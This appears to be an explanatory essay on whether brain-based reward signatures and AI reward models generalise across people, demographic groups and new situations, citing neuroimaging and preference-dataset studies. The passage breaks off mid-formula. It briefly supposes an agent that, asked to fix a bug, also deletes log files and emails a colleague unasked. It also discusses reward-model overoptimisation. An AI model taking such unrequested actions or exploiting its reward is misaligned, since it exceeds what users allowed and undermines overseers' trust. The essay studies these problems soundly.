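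Chang's signature had some success with decisions too. Sixteen people decided whether to accept gambles with various possible gains and losses. In 94% of participants, the signature's average score was higher for accepted gambles than for rejected ones. But people mostly accept gambles with large gains and small losses, so a signal that only tracked the size of the possible loss would do well without reflecting anyone's preferences. The signature responded to the size of the loss, but not reliably to the size of the gain. A signature trained on wins and losses also gave higher scores to more valuable offers in *A randomized proof-of-mechanism trial of TNF antagonism for motivational anhedonia*, where people decided whether money was worth some physical effort. Those scores may not reflect individual preferences either, because most people prefer more money for less effort.

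Chang and colleagues came closer to measuring individual preferences when they estimated each person's loss aversion:

λ = −(effect of the possible loss) / (effect of the possible gain)

In the group's choices, the effect of losses was −0.72 and the effect of gains was 0.43, so λ was about 1.7, meaning that a possible loss counted 1.7 times as much as an equal gain. The researchers then calculated λ again for each person, using the signature's scores in place of the person's choices. The two estimates correlated at 0.48, but with 16 people, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.8. The brain-based λ is also unstable because it divides by the effect of gains on the signature's scores, which was barely distinguishable from zero. This is the study's most relevant test of personal preferences, and it needs repeating with many more people.

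### A shared code and a shared reward function

A signature can work on new people even if they want different things. To see why, separate how much a person values something from how the brain expresses that value:

activity = code(value of the outcome to this person) + noise

If two people's brains encode value in the same way, one brain signature can decode value in both. Suppose one person loves anchovies and the other hates them. The signature would give a high score for the first and a low score for the second, and both scores would be correct. To share a reward function, the two people would have to assign the same values to the same things.

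Everyone values a win more than a loss, so the card game can't show whether people share a code, a reward function, or merely a reaction to being right. Chikazoe's experiment is better evidence for a shared code because it used each person's own ratings and worked across pictures and tastes, but its accuracy was low.

Hunger offers another way to test whether a signature tracks value or the thing being valued. Chang and colleagues applied their signature to 30 people who had looked at the same pictures after ten hours without food and after ten hours without company. In 70% of cases, pictures of food scored higher when the person was hungry. Because the pictures were the same, the signature seems to have detected a change in their value to the person. It failed with pictures of people, which scored higher after isolation in only 47% of cases. If the value of food can change within one person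 over ten hours, a fixed reward function for everyone is unlikely to describe it.

A shared situation can also strongly synchronise people's responses. While 35 people watched an episode of the American football drama *Friday Night Lights*, the signature's score rose and fell similarly in all of them. The average correlation over the episode was 0.35, about as high as in the early visual cortex. The climax leads everyone to support the same team. Fans of the opposing team might have shown the opposite pattern, but the experiment included none. Chang and colleagues also note that synchrony alone doesn't show that the signal reflects reward.

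People can differ in how they compute value as well as in what they value. Some mostly repeat actions that have been rewarded, and others plan ahead using what they know about the task. *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly* (2026) reports brain scans of 179 people making a series of decisions. It found that valuation signals in the brain varied with these differences in behaviour.

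Reward signatures work across people, which on this evidence supports a shared response to outcomes that almost everyone welcomes and, more weakly, a shared code for pleasantness. It does not support a shared human reward function. A shared code would still be useful, because researchers could measure what a new person values without first training a decoder on that person. But they would have to scan that person, so a developer could use the signature in place of an annotator's click on "A" or "B" but would still need annotators who represent the public.

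Brain activity might nevertheless predict the public's reactions better than clicks do. PsyPost's *neuroimaging data reveals a common currency for effective communication* describes research on more than 700 messages, such as advertisements and health campaigns. Certain brain responses predicted how well the messages would work on the wider public, and these responses generalised better than people's own opinions of them. The effect was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. The finding concerns average reactions, so it would help a reward model predict what most people respond to, which isn't always what they would approve of on reflection.

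### Brain signals in AI training

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 research roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, discusses inferring the brain's loss functions, the quantities that learning in the brain tends to reduce. AI developers could then train systems on similar objectives. A January 2026 proposal called reinforcement learning from human brain would also use brain signals in AI training. Reward signatures are much more limited than a loss function. They detect a few outcomes that people have experienced in a scanner, whereas a training objective has to score whatever an AI system produces, including things no one has encountered.

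Attempts to train language models on brain data have had mixed results. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), Karpov and colleagues fine-tuned several models on scans of people judging moral situations. This did not clearly improve how well the models' internal activity matched the brain data. They used small models, such as BERT, so larger ones might learn more from the same scans.

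Moussa and Toneva (2025) had more success with a method they call brain-tuning. They fine-tuned speech models to predict the brain activity of several listeners at once, and the models then needed less data to predict a new listener's activity. This is the kind of adaptation described in the previous section. It concerns how brains respond to speech, and a model can get better at predicting those responses without learning anything about what the listener wants.

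Santaniello and colleagues (2025) came closer to using the brain as a source of reward. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp and is much cheaper and more portable than fMRI. Their classifiers used people's brain activity to predict how well an AI agent was doing at tasks such as simple video games. Fine-tuning the classifiers on a little of each new person's data improved performance on those people.

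In that study, the quality of the agent's play was the same whoever was watching, so a decoder could succeed by detecting a common reaction to success and failure, as with wins and losses in the card game. To test for personal preferences, researchers could train a decoder on one group, show new people pairs of AI responses on which they disagree, and check whether the decoder predicts each person's choice.

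## Groups missing from the training data

Holding out people at random tests a model on people much like those it was trained on, because the same recruitment produced both groups. The result is an average:

overall accuracy = Σ (group's share of the sample) × (accuracy for that group)

A group that makes up 2% of the sample hardly affects this average, and a group missing from the sample doesn't affect it at all. The margin of error doesn't account for missing groups either, because resampling can only draw people already in the dataset. PRISM, for example, includes only English speakers, so no split of it can show how well a reward model predicts the preferences of people who don't speak English.

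### Errors for African American participants

*Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* (Li, Bzdok and colleagues, 2022) compared prediction errors for African American and white American participants in two large datasets. The sample from the Human Connectome Project had 948 adults aged 22 to 37, of whom 76% were white and 129 were African American. The sample from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study (ABCD) had 5,351 children aged 9 to 11, of whom 56% were white and 635 were African American.

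The models used connectivity at rest to predict measures of cognition, personality and mental health. Roughly, they predicted a person's score as a weighted average of the training participants' scores, with more weight on people with similar connectivity. Someone who resembled few of the training participants would therefore get a prediction based mostly on people unlike them.

The two groups also differed in other ways that could affect accuracy, so Li and colleagues paired African American participants with similar white participants. An algorithm chose the pairs that minimised the total difference in age, gender, head movement and the score to be predicted. For the children, it also matched on head size and parents' education. This produced between 192 and 301 pairs of children, depending on the measure. Of the 129 African American adults, 28 were too hard to match. They were more often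 women, and tended to have less education and lower incomes. The comparison therefore leaves out some of the people least like the majority of the sample.

For each group, the researchers calculated:

accuracy = 1 − (mean squared error in the group) / (variance of the scores in the training data)

A perfect model gets 1, and a model that guesses the average for everyone gets about 0. The table shows how many measures the models predicted significantly better for one group than for the other:

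| Training data | Tested on | Better for white participants | Better for African American participants | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Adults | 42 | 0 | 9 |
| Everyone | Children | 20 | 5 | 11 |
| White children only | Children | 25 | 1 | 10 |
| Equal numbers of both | Children | 22 | 5 | 9 |
| African American children only | Children | 18 | 8 | 10 |

These counts show how widespread the differences were, not how large. They also include many measures that the models could hardly predict for anyone. In adults, the models predicted six measures reasonably well, and five of these favoured white participants. In children, they predicted ten reasonably well, of which four favoured white participants and one favoured African American participants. The pattern is clearer in adults, though the adult result rests on only 101 matched pairs.

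The result also depends partly on how accuracy is defined. Suppose a model predicts scores of 8, 9 and 10 for three people who actually score 10, 11 and 12. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is two points too low. Li and colleagues found that, for several behavioural measures, predictions had lower error for white participants but higher correlation for African American participants, partly because of shifts like this.

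Among the children, the models tended to underestimate African American participants' cognitive scores and overestimate their social problems and rule-breaking, compared with white participants. A diagnostic tool based on these predictions could diagnose more African American children with conditions they don't have.

The model trained on African American children was more accurate for them than one trained on the same number of white children, but it still predicted 18 measures better for white children. Li and colleagues suggest that steps before training may contribute to this gap, since the standard brain templates and maps of brain regions come mostly from white participants and some behavioural tests may be less valid for minorities. A developer who recruits a new group of annotators could have a similar problem if the instructions and candidate responses were designed for the original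 group.

As Li and colleagues stress, none of this shows a biological difference between races. Participants reported their own race, which is associated with schooling, income, neighbourhood and health care. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* also used Human Connectome Project data and found that lifestyle factors partly accounted for the link between race and connectivity.

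### People who did not fit the profile

Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, started with the models' errors and asked who they affected, whereas Li and colleagues compared errors between groups they had already chosen. Their main dataset had 129 people from Yale, with a wide range of ages and psychiatric diagnoses. Greene, Shen and colleagues used models to classify each person's scores on 16 cognitive tests as high or low from their connectivity, leaving out people near the average.

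The researchers held out one person at a time and trained the model 100 times on different balanced selections of the others. A person's misclassification frequency is the share of those 100 models that got the person wrong. The models beat chance on 14 of the 16 tests, averaging 68% accuracy with the best scan for each test. Most people were nearly always classified correctly, but a smaller number were nearly always misclassified.

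That consistency is less surprising given that the 100 training sets overlapped heavily and would tend to produce similar models. The errors also recurred across separate scans, in which people rested, watched films or did various tasks, and this is more informative. Errors also tended to affect the same people across similar cognitive tests.

Greene and colleagues then compared misclassification frequency with 15 facts about each person, separately for low and high scorers. A positive correlation in the table means that people with more of the characteristic were misclassified more often:

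| Characteristic | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.32 | −0.33 |
| Age | −0.38 | 0.32 |
| Head movement | −0.40 | 0.48 |

The models more often misclassified low scorers with a lot of education and high scorers with little. They also more often mistook high scorers for low scorers when those people were older or moved more in the scanner. The median misclassification frequency was 0.19 higher for high scorers who did not identify as white than for those who did, and 0.14 higher for white low scorers than for other low scorers. The models had no direct information about anyone's race or education.

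Suppose, for example, that 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers have a degree, and that education leaves some trace in the scans. A model that detected only education would be right 80% of the time. It would be wrong about every high scorer without a degree and every low scorer with one, however many times they were scanned. Its 80% accuracy would look like evidence that it had found the brain basis of cognitive ability.

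In most cases, the connectivity patterns that Greene and colleagues' models used were still related to test scores after the researchers accounted for all the personal characteristics. The models seem to have learned a mixture of cognitive ability and the social profile that went with it in the sample. That profile depended on who was recruited. Psychiatric symptoms were related to test scores in the Yale data and in a second dataset from UCLA, but not in the Human Connectome Project, which had recruited healthy people.

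The pattern of errors also carried over between datasets. A model trained only on people misclassified in one dataset did better than chance on those misclassified in another, and worse than chance on those classified correctly. Greene and colleagues see this as evidence that different groups need different models. But part of the result follows from how they formed the groups. With only two possible answers, reversing the original model's predictions corrects them for everyone it got wrong. If the original models resemble each other across datasets, the reversed ones will too. The links with education, age and race are better evidence of a stereotype, because the researchers did not use those characteristics to form the groups.

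### Who supplied the preferences

Kirk and colleagues recruited the 1,500 participants for PRISM, a preference dataset, through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they drew samples that resembled the census population. They also ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere to balance the world's regions. The participants still skew white, Western and educated.

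Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English. A data-labelling company recruited the annotators, and a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The dataset covers only five countries, but it has far more data per country than PRISM. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another international dataset, counts 53,988 rows from India and 32,648 from Brazil in Community Alignment after dropping every prompt the annotators did not write.

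In PRISM, the popularity of AI models varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking of 21 models, Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, because random samples of 100 participants also gave quite different rankings. People in different regions asked about different things too, which affects how well each model does.

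Kirk and colleagues also simulated one group choosing an AI model for everyone. They drew a sample of participants, found the model those participants rated highest, and measured how much other people liked it. In the US data, letting 100 men choose gave worse results for the whole population than letting a representative sample of 100 people choose. Letting 100 white people choose gave slightly better results on average, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred that sample, but the results were worse for people who weren't white.

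US participants rated the most popular model's answer highest only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside up to three others. Some of that disagreement is between groups, but much is between individuals in the same group.

### Differences within countries and between them

The largest study of this question found that preferences varied much more within countries than between them. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and chose one of four responses to each.

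Most sets of responses varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression. These dimensions explain large differences between countries when people answer questions about God, abortion or national pride. In Zhang's survey, people within each country varied widely, but the dimensions did not explain differences between countries.

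Part of that variation may come from people choosing inconsistently rather than from lasting differences in their values. Each person's score on a dimension is an average over roughly seven prompts, with each choice counted as 0, 0.5 or 1. If everyone chose at random, these averages would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Repeating some prompts would show how much of the spread is stable. The finding about countries covers only everyday requests, and prompts about religion or politics might divide countries more.

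The responses annotators are shown can also hide a group's preferences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for help with a loss and would prefer an answer that draws on their faith. If the model offers only secular answers, that preference never enters the data, however many religious annotators the developer recruits. When the researchers sampled four ordinary responses from one model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for diverse values, as the researchers did for Community Alignment, raised this to 60%.

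### Whose opinions reward models match

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in US surveys, using 493 questions, and did a similar comparison with PRISM. For each survey question, the reward model scored every possible answer. Yang turned the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of answer a = exp(r(a)) / Σ exp(r(c))

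where r is the reward and the sum runs over all the answers. The match with a group is 1 minus the distance between these shares and the group's actual answers, divided by the largest possible distance.

The match between reward models and groups of people depended more on the model than on the group. For PRISM participants as a whole, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the model. But the survey groups tended to rank in a similar order across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income groups, at 0.91, and much lower for ethnic groups, at 0.30. The best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

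This ranking may reflect the scale of the models' rewards rather than whose opinions they share. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten leaves its preferred answer the same but makes the shares much more extreme. A model with small differences between rewards spreads its shares almost evenly, so it will match any group whose members are evenly divided. Several such models would rank the groups alike even if they favoured different answers. Groups with more extreme political views were among the worst matches, which fits this explanation. Comparing each model's top answer with each group's most common answer would avoid the problem.

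Yang also added a description of a demographic group to the prompt, and found no evidence that this reliably improved the match with that group. The reward models date from 2023, so newer ones may respond better to such descriptions. Survey answers are also quite different from chatbot responses, so a reward model may score the two differently.

### Weak predictors of individual preferences

One objection to all these group comparisons is that demographic categories predict individual preferences poorly. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, who gave a model separate components for each age group, gender or other category of annotator. This model did no better than one without the information, or one in which the researchers had shuffled people between categories. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues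 (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, cite similar evidence that information about annotators did not improve predictions for new annotators. In *PEBS*, too, recorded traits explained almost none of the differences in how people used the rating scale.

One reply is that single categories are too crude. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* reports that richer combinations of attributes substantially help explain how annotators differ. But five attributes with five values each allow 3,125 combinations, more than twice the number of people in PRISM. A detailed combination can therefore almost identify an individual, so the strongest test of this claim would use annotators absent from the training data.

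A better reply is that a category can be a poor guide to individuals and still produce a large gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second prefer response A to response B. If choices of A count as 1 and choices of B as 0, the variation splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

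0.25 = 0.01 + 0.24

Group membership explains only 4% of the variation, and knowing it raises the best possible accuracy from 50% to just 60%. But a reward model trained only on the first group will favour A for everyone, which will be right for 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. An AI system trained with that reward model would keep giving the second group the answer most of its members like less.

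Including a few people from the second group would still leave A with the higher score. If they made up 10% of the annotators, 58% of the pool would prefer A, and the difference between the two scores under the Bradley-Terry formula would fall from 0.41 to 0.32.

The size of a group difference also depends on the topic. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues note that annotators' backgrounds seem to matter most when the content concerns their own identity, such as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic text. A test with only general prompts could miss such a difference, so a developer should include prompts on which the groups are likely to disagree.

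### Tests for a missing group

To measure the cost of leaving out a group, a developer can hold out the whole group, but this test needs a comparison. The group's preferences may be harder to predict even for a model trained on them. Half of the group's annotators can serve as the test set. The developer then trains one model without anyone from the group, and another in which the other half of the group replaces the same number of annotators from elsewhere. Both models face the same prompts, which are new to both. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

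| Training data | New annotators from other groups | New annotators from the held-out group |
|---|---|---|
| Group left out | 68% | 58% |
| Group included | 67% | 63% |

Leaving the group out of the training data lowers accuracy for that group by five points. A four-point gap remains when the group is included, and gaps also remained for many of Li's measures after training on African American children. The remaining gap could come from less consistent answers, unsuitable prompts, or preferences that conflict with the majority's. Asking some annotators the same questions twice would help to distinguish inconsistent answers from the other two causes.

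Community Alignment is large enough for a developer to hold out a country, but leaving out Brazil would also remove nearly all the Portuguese text. A drop in accuracy on Brazilian annotators could then come from the language instead of their preferences. To check, the developer could translate test comparisons from the other countries into Portuguese. If accuracy drops on those too, language is at least part of the cause. Recruitment can cause the same confusion. Almost all of the less-educated annotators in Verhoeven's study had joined in one wave, which made it hard to separate the effect of education from that of the wave.

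The developer should report accuracy for the worst group as well as the average. A reward model that is right 72% of the time for nine tenths of people and 52% of the time for the rest has an average accuracy of 70%, even though it is barely better than guessing for the minority.

However, the lowest of many scores tends to be low partly by chance. Suppose there are 20 groups of 20 annotators, each annotator provides 50 labels, and the true accuracy is 65% in every group. If accuracy varies between people by 8 points, as in the earlier examples, each group's score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the lowest-scoring group will typically score about 61%. To avoid this error, the developer can identify the worst group using half of each group's annotators and measure its accuracy on the other half.

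To check whether errors follow group membership in general, the developer can calculate each annotator's accuracy and compare the differences between groups with those that appear after shuffling the group labels among annotators. Li and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles. As with resampling, the shuffling has to keep each annotator's answers together.

Greene's results show why equal accuracy across groups isn't enough. Her models made opposite mistakes about white and non-white participants, and such mistakes can cancel out in each group's average. Similarly, a reward model might learn that people who write in a certain dialect usually prefer formal answers, and then misjudge responses for those who want casual ones. A developer can test for this by rewriting the prompts in standard English without changing the request. If the reward model then ranks the responses differently, it was using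 the dialect to predict what the person wanted.

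## Moving from task to rest, and from training prompts to deployment

A model can also fail on people from its training data when their situation changes. For a brain model, the most extreme change is from a task to the resting state, in which the person has no task and sees no changing stimulus. Participants usually lie still for five to fifteen minutes and look at a small cross or close their eyes. Some plan dinner, some worry about the scanner noise, and some fall asleep, but the researchers rarely know who did what.

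Models trained on tasks depend on shared stimuli and labels, which a resting scan lacks. Hyperalignment matches two brains by their responses to the same moment of a film, but nothing links the tenth minute of one person's rest to the tenth minute of another's. A decoder trained to tell faces from buildings will classify every moment of rest as one or the other, because it has no other outputs, and researchers have no record of the person's thoughts to check the results against.

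Researchers can still measure functional connectivity, because it doesn't depend on when events happened. Dividing the brain into 268 regions gives a pattern of 35,778 connections, which they can compare between people and between rest and tasks.

### Behaviour that nobody asked for

A reward model is in a similar position when it scores behaviour that no one has asked for or judged. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on answers to prompts, then uses it to train an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools). A user asks the agent to fix a bug, and it also deletes some old log files and emails a colleague. No annotator has compared deleting the files with leaving them alone, but the reward model still returns a score. By analogy, this could be called a resting-state-like shift, though the term is not established.

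The analogy is loose because the agent, unlike a resting person, has a task, and its actions leave a record. Annotators can read that record later and say whether deleting the files was acceptable, so the labels are missing only because nobody has collected them. A resting scan is much harder to label afterwards because people remember little of what passed through their minds.

### Recognising the person in a new state

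A person's connectivity pattern is often distinctive enough to identify them in another scan, even when they are doing something different. Finn, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting*, used data from 126 people in the Human Connectome Project, each scanned twice at rest and four times during tasks. They took each person's connectivity pattern from one scan and looked for the most similar pattern in another. Between the two resting scans, the most similar pattern belonged to the same person 93–94% of the time. When at least one scan came from a task, this happened 54–87% of the time, still far above the roughly 1% expected from guessing.

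*Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors, Not Cognitive or Daily Variation* (Gratton, Laumann and colleagues, 2018) compared sources of variation in brain connectivity in nine people, each scanned in ten sessions at rest and during several tasks. Most of a person's connectivity pattern was either common to everyone or a stable feature of that individual. The task and the day made much smaller differences.

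This stability can make a model look as if it works across states when it has only learned the person. Suppose researchers train a model on task scans to predict a yes-or-no trait that half of the participants have, then test it on resting scans of the same people. A model could simply find the most similar training scan and copy that person's answer. If it finds the right person 54% of the time, and is right by luck in half of the other cases, its accuracy is

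0.54 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.77

If 87% of people were identified correctly, the accuracy would be about 94%. The researchers might conclude that they had found a sign of the trait that persists from task to rest, but the model would score 50% on new people. They can avoid this mistake by training only on task scans and testing on resting scans of other people.

A reward model that identifies annotators by their writing can give the same false impression. If the original annotators start the conversations and judge the agent's unrequested actions in them, good accuracy is weak evidence that the model scores such actions correctly for anyone else.

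Some states are more informative than others, even when the underlying pattern is stable. In *Task-induced brain state manipulation improves prediction of individual traits*, Greene, Gao and colleagues (2018) predicted fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from connectivity. In two large datasets, models built from task scans did better than those built from resting scans. The best task model explained over 20% of the differences between people, compared with less than 6% for rest. The 20% comes from the most favourable combination of task and sex, so the typical advantage was smaller, but task scans consistently did better. A task seems to bring out differences that are hard to see at rest.

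Researchers can nevertheless predict some task activity from rest. In *Task-free MRI predicts individual differences in brain activity during task performance*, Tavor, Parker Jones and colleagues (2016) trained a model to predict task activity from features of the resting brain, using data from people scanned both at rest and during tasks. The model then predicted activity maps for 47 task comparisons in a person left out of training, using only that person's task-free scans. The predictions tended to match the person's own maps better than other people's.

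Tavor's result is a cross-person test because the model had no task data from the new person. To link rest to task, it still needed both kinds of data from other participants. A developer who wants to predict reactions to unrequested behaviour similarly needs some annotators who judge both ordinary answers and unrequested actions. They should also judge cases in which the agent did nothing, since people may object to an agent that notices a problem and ignores it.

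### Unfamiliar films

Where labels exist, researchers can measure how much a change of situation costs. The Algonauts 2025 competition asked teams to predict four people's brain activity during films. The winning model, *TRIBE*, combined features from the pictures, sound and transcript. It had trained on more than 80 hours of scans per person, recorded during six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and four films. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged over 1,000 brain regions:

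| Test material | Average of four people | Lowest and highest person |
|---|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | 0.32 | 0.28–0.34 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.26 | 0.24–0.28 |
| *Princess Mononoke* | 0.24 | 0.16–0.29 |
| *Passe-partout*, a children's programme | 0.23 | 0.16–0.28 |
| *World of Tomorrow*, a cartoon | 0.19 | 0.16–0.22 |
| *Planet Earth* | 0.19 | 0.15–0.23 |
| A silent Charlie Chaplin film | 0.17 | 0.11–0.22 |

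The average correlation over the six unfamiliar films was 0.21, a third lower than the 0.32 for *Friends*. The variance explained fell by more than half, from about 0.10 to 0.04. All four people were in the training data, and the model has a separate output layer for each of them, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on anyone else.

Some of the drop may come from the films and their viewers rather than from the model. The Chaplin film has no dialogue or sound, so there is less activity to predict in viewers' hearing and speech areas. People may also respond less consistently to some films than to others, and *TRIBE*'s noise ceiling can't be used to correct for this because it comes from two films in the training set. Similarity of genre to the training films is a poor guide to how well the model does. The training set included *Life*, a BBC nature documentary, but the model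 did worse on *Planet Earth*, also a nature documentary, than on a crime film or a Japanese animation.

How much scores fell with the shift also depended on the person. Subject 1 had the highest score of the four on *Friends* and the lowest on *Planet Earth*. An average over people or over films would hide this. The equivalent for a reward model would be an annotator whose preferences it predicts well in casual conversation but badly on medical questions.

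Among the best teams, the choice of model affected scores much less than the change of films did. The top five teams' average scores on unfamiliar films ranged from 0.206 to 0.215. The gap between a good model and a basic one was larger than that range, and it grew outside the training material.

### New levels of a familiar game

*Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame leads to brittle brain encoding* (Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues, 2026) studies a smaller change of situation. Five people each played 22 levels of Super Mario Bros for about 15 hours in a scanner. The researchers used 20 levels for training and kept two for testing. They trained small neural networks to play the game, to imitate each player's button presses, or to reproduce the features of an image-recognition network. They then fitted a regression to predict brain activity from the networks' internal activity.

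On new playthroughs of the 20 familiar levels, the game-playing network predicted brain activity best. An untrained network, which applies random operations to the picture, explained about 6–7% of the variance, and the game-playing network explained only about one percentage point more. On the two new levels, all the networks' scores dropped sharply, and the network that imitated image-recognition features often did worse than always predicting the average activity.

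The study's reviewers disagree about the cause in their published reviews. One points out that the untrained network's score dropped too. Its weights had never adapted to any level, so the cause may be the regression, which could have overfitted to the training levels. Another replies that the regression was not fitted to either test set, so it can't explain why scores were higher on one than on the other. This reviewer suspects that the two held-out levels are unusually different, or that something went wrong in the analysis.

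The first explanation could still hold despite that objection, because both test sets contained new playthroughs but one used levels that the regression had learned from. The regression could have learned that a certain arrangement of pixels goes with a jump on level 3. That would help with another attempt at level 3 but not with a level that looks different. Familiar and new prompts differ in the same way in the crossed design.

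There is also some support for the suspicion that the two held-out levels happened to be hard to predict. Across the familiar levels, the game-playing and imitating networks had almost the same pattern of good and bad scores, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.99, so some levels are evidently easier to predict than others, whichever network the researchers use. Paugam and colleagues could test this by holding out a different pair of levels in each of 11 rounds, so that every level is held out once.

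The players had practised all 22 levels, so the two held-out levels were new to the model but not to the people. This is common in deployment, where a user's request may be routine for the user but unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

### Reward models on other preference datasets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others meant to capture the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. They were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from the original labels and then labels the data for a larger one. They also trained the larger model on the original labels, which gives a clearer view of the shift. These are the accuracies for a Llama model with eight billion weights:

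| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 is about 12 points less accurate than the one trained on Anthropic Helpful. This comparison within a column is fairer than the 18-point drop along the first row, because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict, and a model trained on it reaches only 72.6%. Some of the 12-point gap may come from the amount of training data, since Anthropic Helpful has more than six times as many comparisons as HelpSteer3. Size can't explain the whole gap, because the model trained on Anthropic Helpful is also about 12 points worse on HelpSteer3 than the one trained there.

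Testing on a different dataset from the one used in training lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points across all the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and two families of models. But a Llama model trained on RAIL, a harmlessness dataset, scored 96.5% on another, PKU-SafeRLHF, while the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89.3%. So a developer can't assume that the training data closest to the test data are the best.

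Learning from the small model's labels added little to the problem, at 1.2 points on average with the standard method. Le and colleagues reduced this to 0.2 points by adding a penalty during training:

total penalty = preference penalty + λ × (average squared change in the model's internal activity)

The second term keeps the reward model's representation of each response close to that of the language model it started from, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The idea is that the original language model already represents many qualities that matter to people, and that training on one narrow dataset can distort them. The penalty did not always help. One model trained with it on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of the small model that had labelled its data.

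Le and colleagues acknowledge that almost everything changes between their datasets. The average prompt is 565 tokens long in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful (a token is a word or part of a word). UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4, not from people. The drop therefore combines the effects of new annotators, prompts, response styles and instructions. To isolate the effect of the annotators, a developer could ask some of HelpSteer3's annotators to judge comparisons from Anthropic Helpful. If the HelpSteer3 model still did badly on their answers, new annotators could not be the main reason for the drop.

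In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) separate two of the other changes by testing reward models on familiar and new prompts, each with responses from familiar and new language models. This is the crossed design, with the language models that write the responses in place of annotators. New models matter because the answers of a system in training move away from those the annotators saw, so the system gradually becomes a new model itself.

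Hong and colleagues also propose a penalty that discourages extreme scores by keeping the sum of rewards in each training batch near zero. In a later experiment, a system trained with such a reward model wrote answers that were 40% shorter and won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. The shorter answers fit the earlier evidence that reward models reward length in too many cases.

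### Unseen prompts in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased and written by real users. The prompts cover subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, and for most of them the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, which reused prompts from existing tests.

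Much of that difference comes from the format. The original benchmark offered two responses and the new one offers four, so the chance of guessing correctly fell from 50% to 25%. By the same bell-curve conversion as for the image decoders, a model that picks the better of two responses 90% of the time will pick the best of four about 78% of the time. The change in format alone therefore accounts for about 12 of the 20 points. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best scores on the two benchmarks as 94% and 84%. By the same rough conversion, 94% would become 86%, so the top models may lose very little from the new prompts.

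There is better evidence that developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark. Malik and colleagues trained some of their own reward models, and these ranked more similarly on the two benchmarks than other developers' models did. The result suggests tuning but doesn't prove it, because models trained with one recipe would probably rank more similarly anyway.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. For 113 reward models, they had a language model write 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The benchmark was much less informative when they used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good systems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024)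 had found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

The match between the reward model and the system mattered more. Results fell significantly when the two started from different base models, or when the reward model learned from different prompts than those used in reinforcement learning. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the system. Choosing among 16 answers keeps a system close to what it would have written anyway, but reinforcement learning can take it much further, to responses that a fixed benchmark can't include because they don't exist yet.

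### A shift that training causes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a system moves away from its starting point. Human labels were too expensive for this, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model with six billion weights and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained a system to maximise the smaller models' scores.

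They measured the system's movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if its responses are as likely as before and grows as they change. For a system that writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

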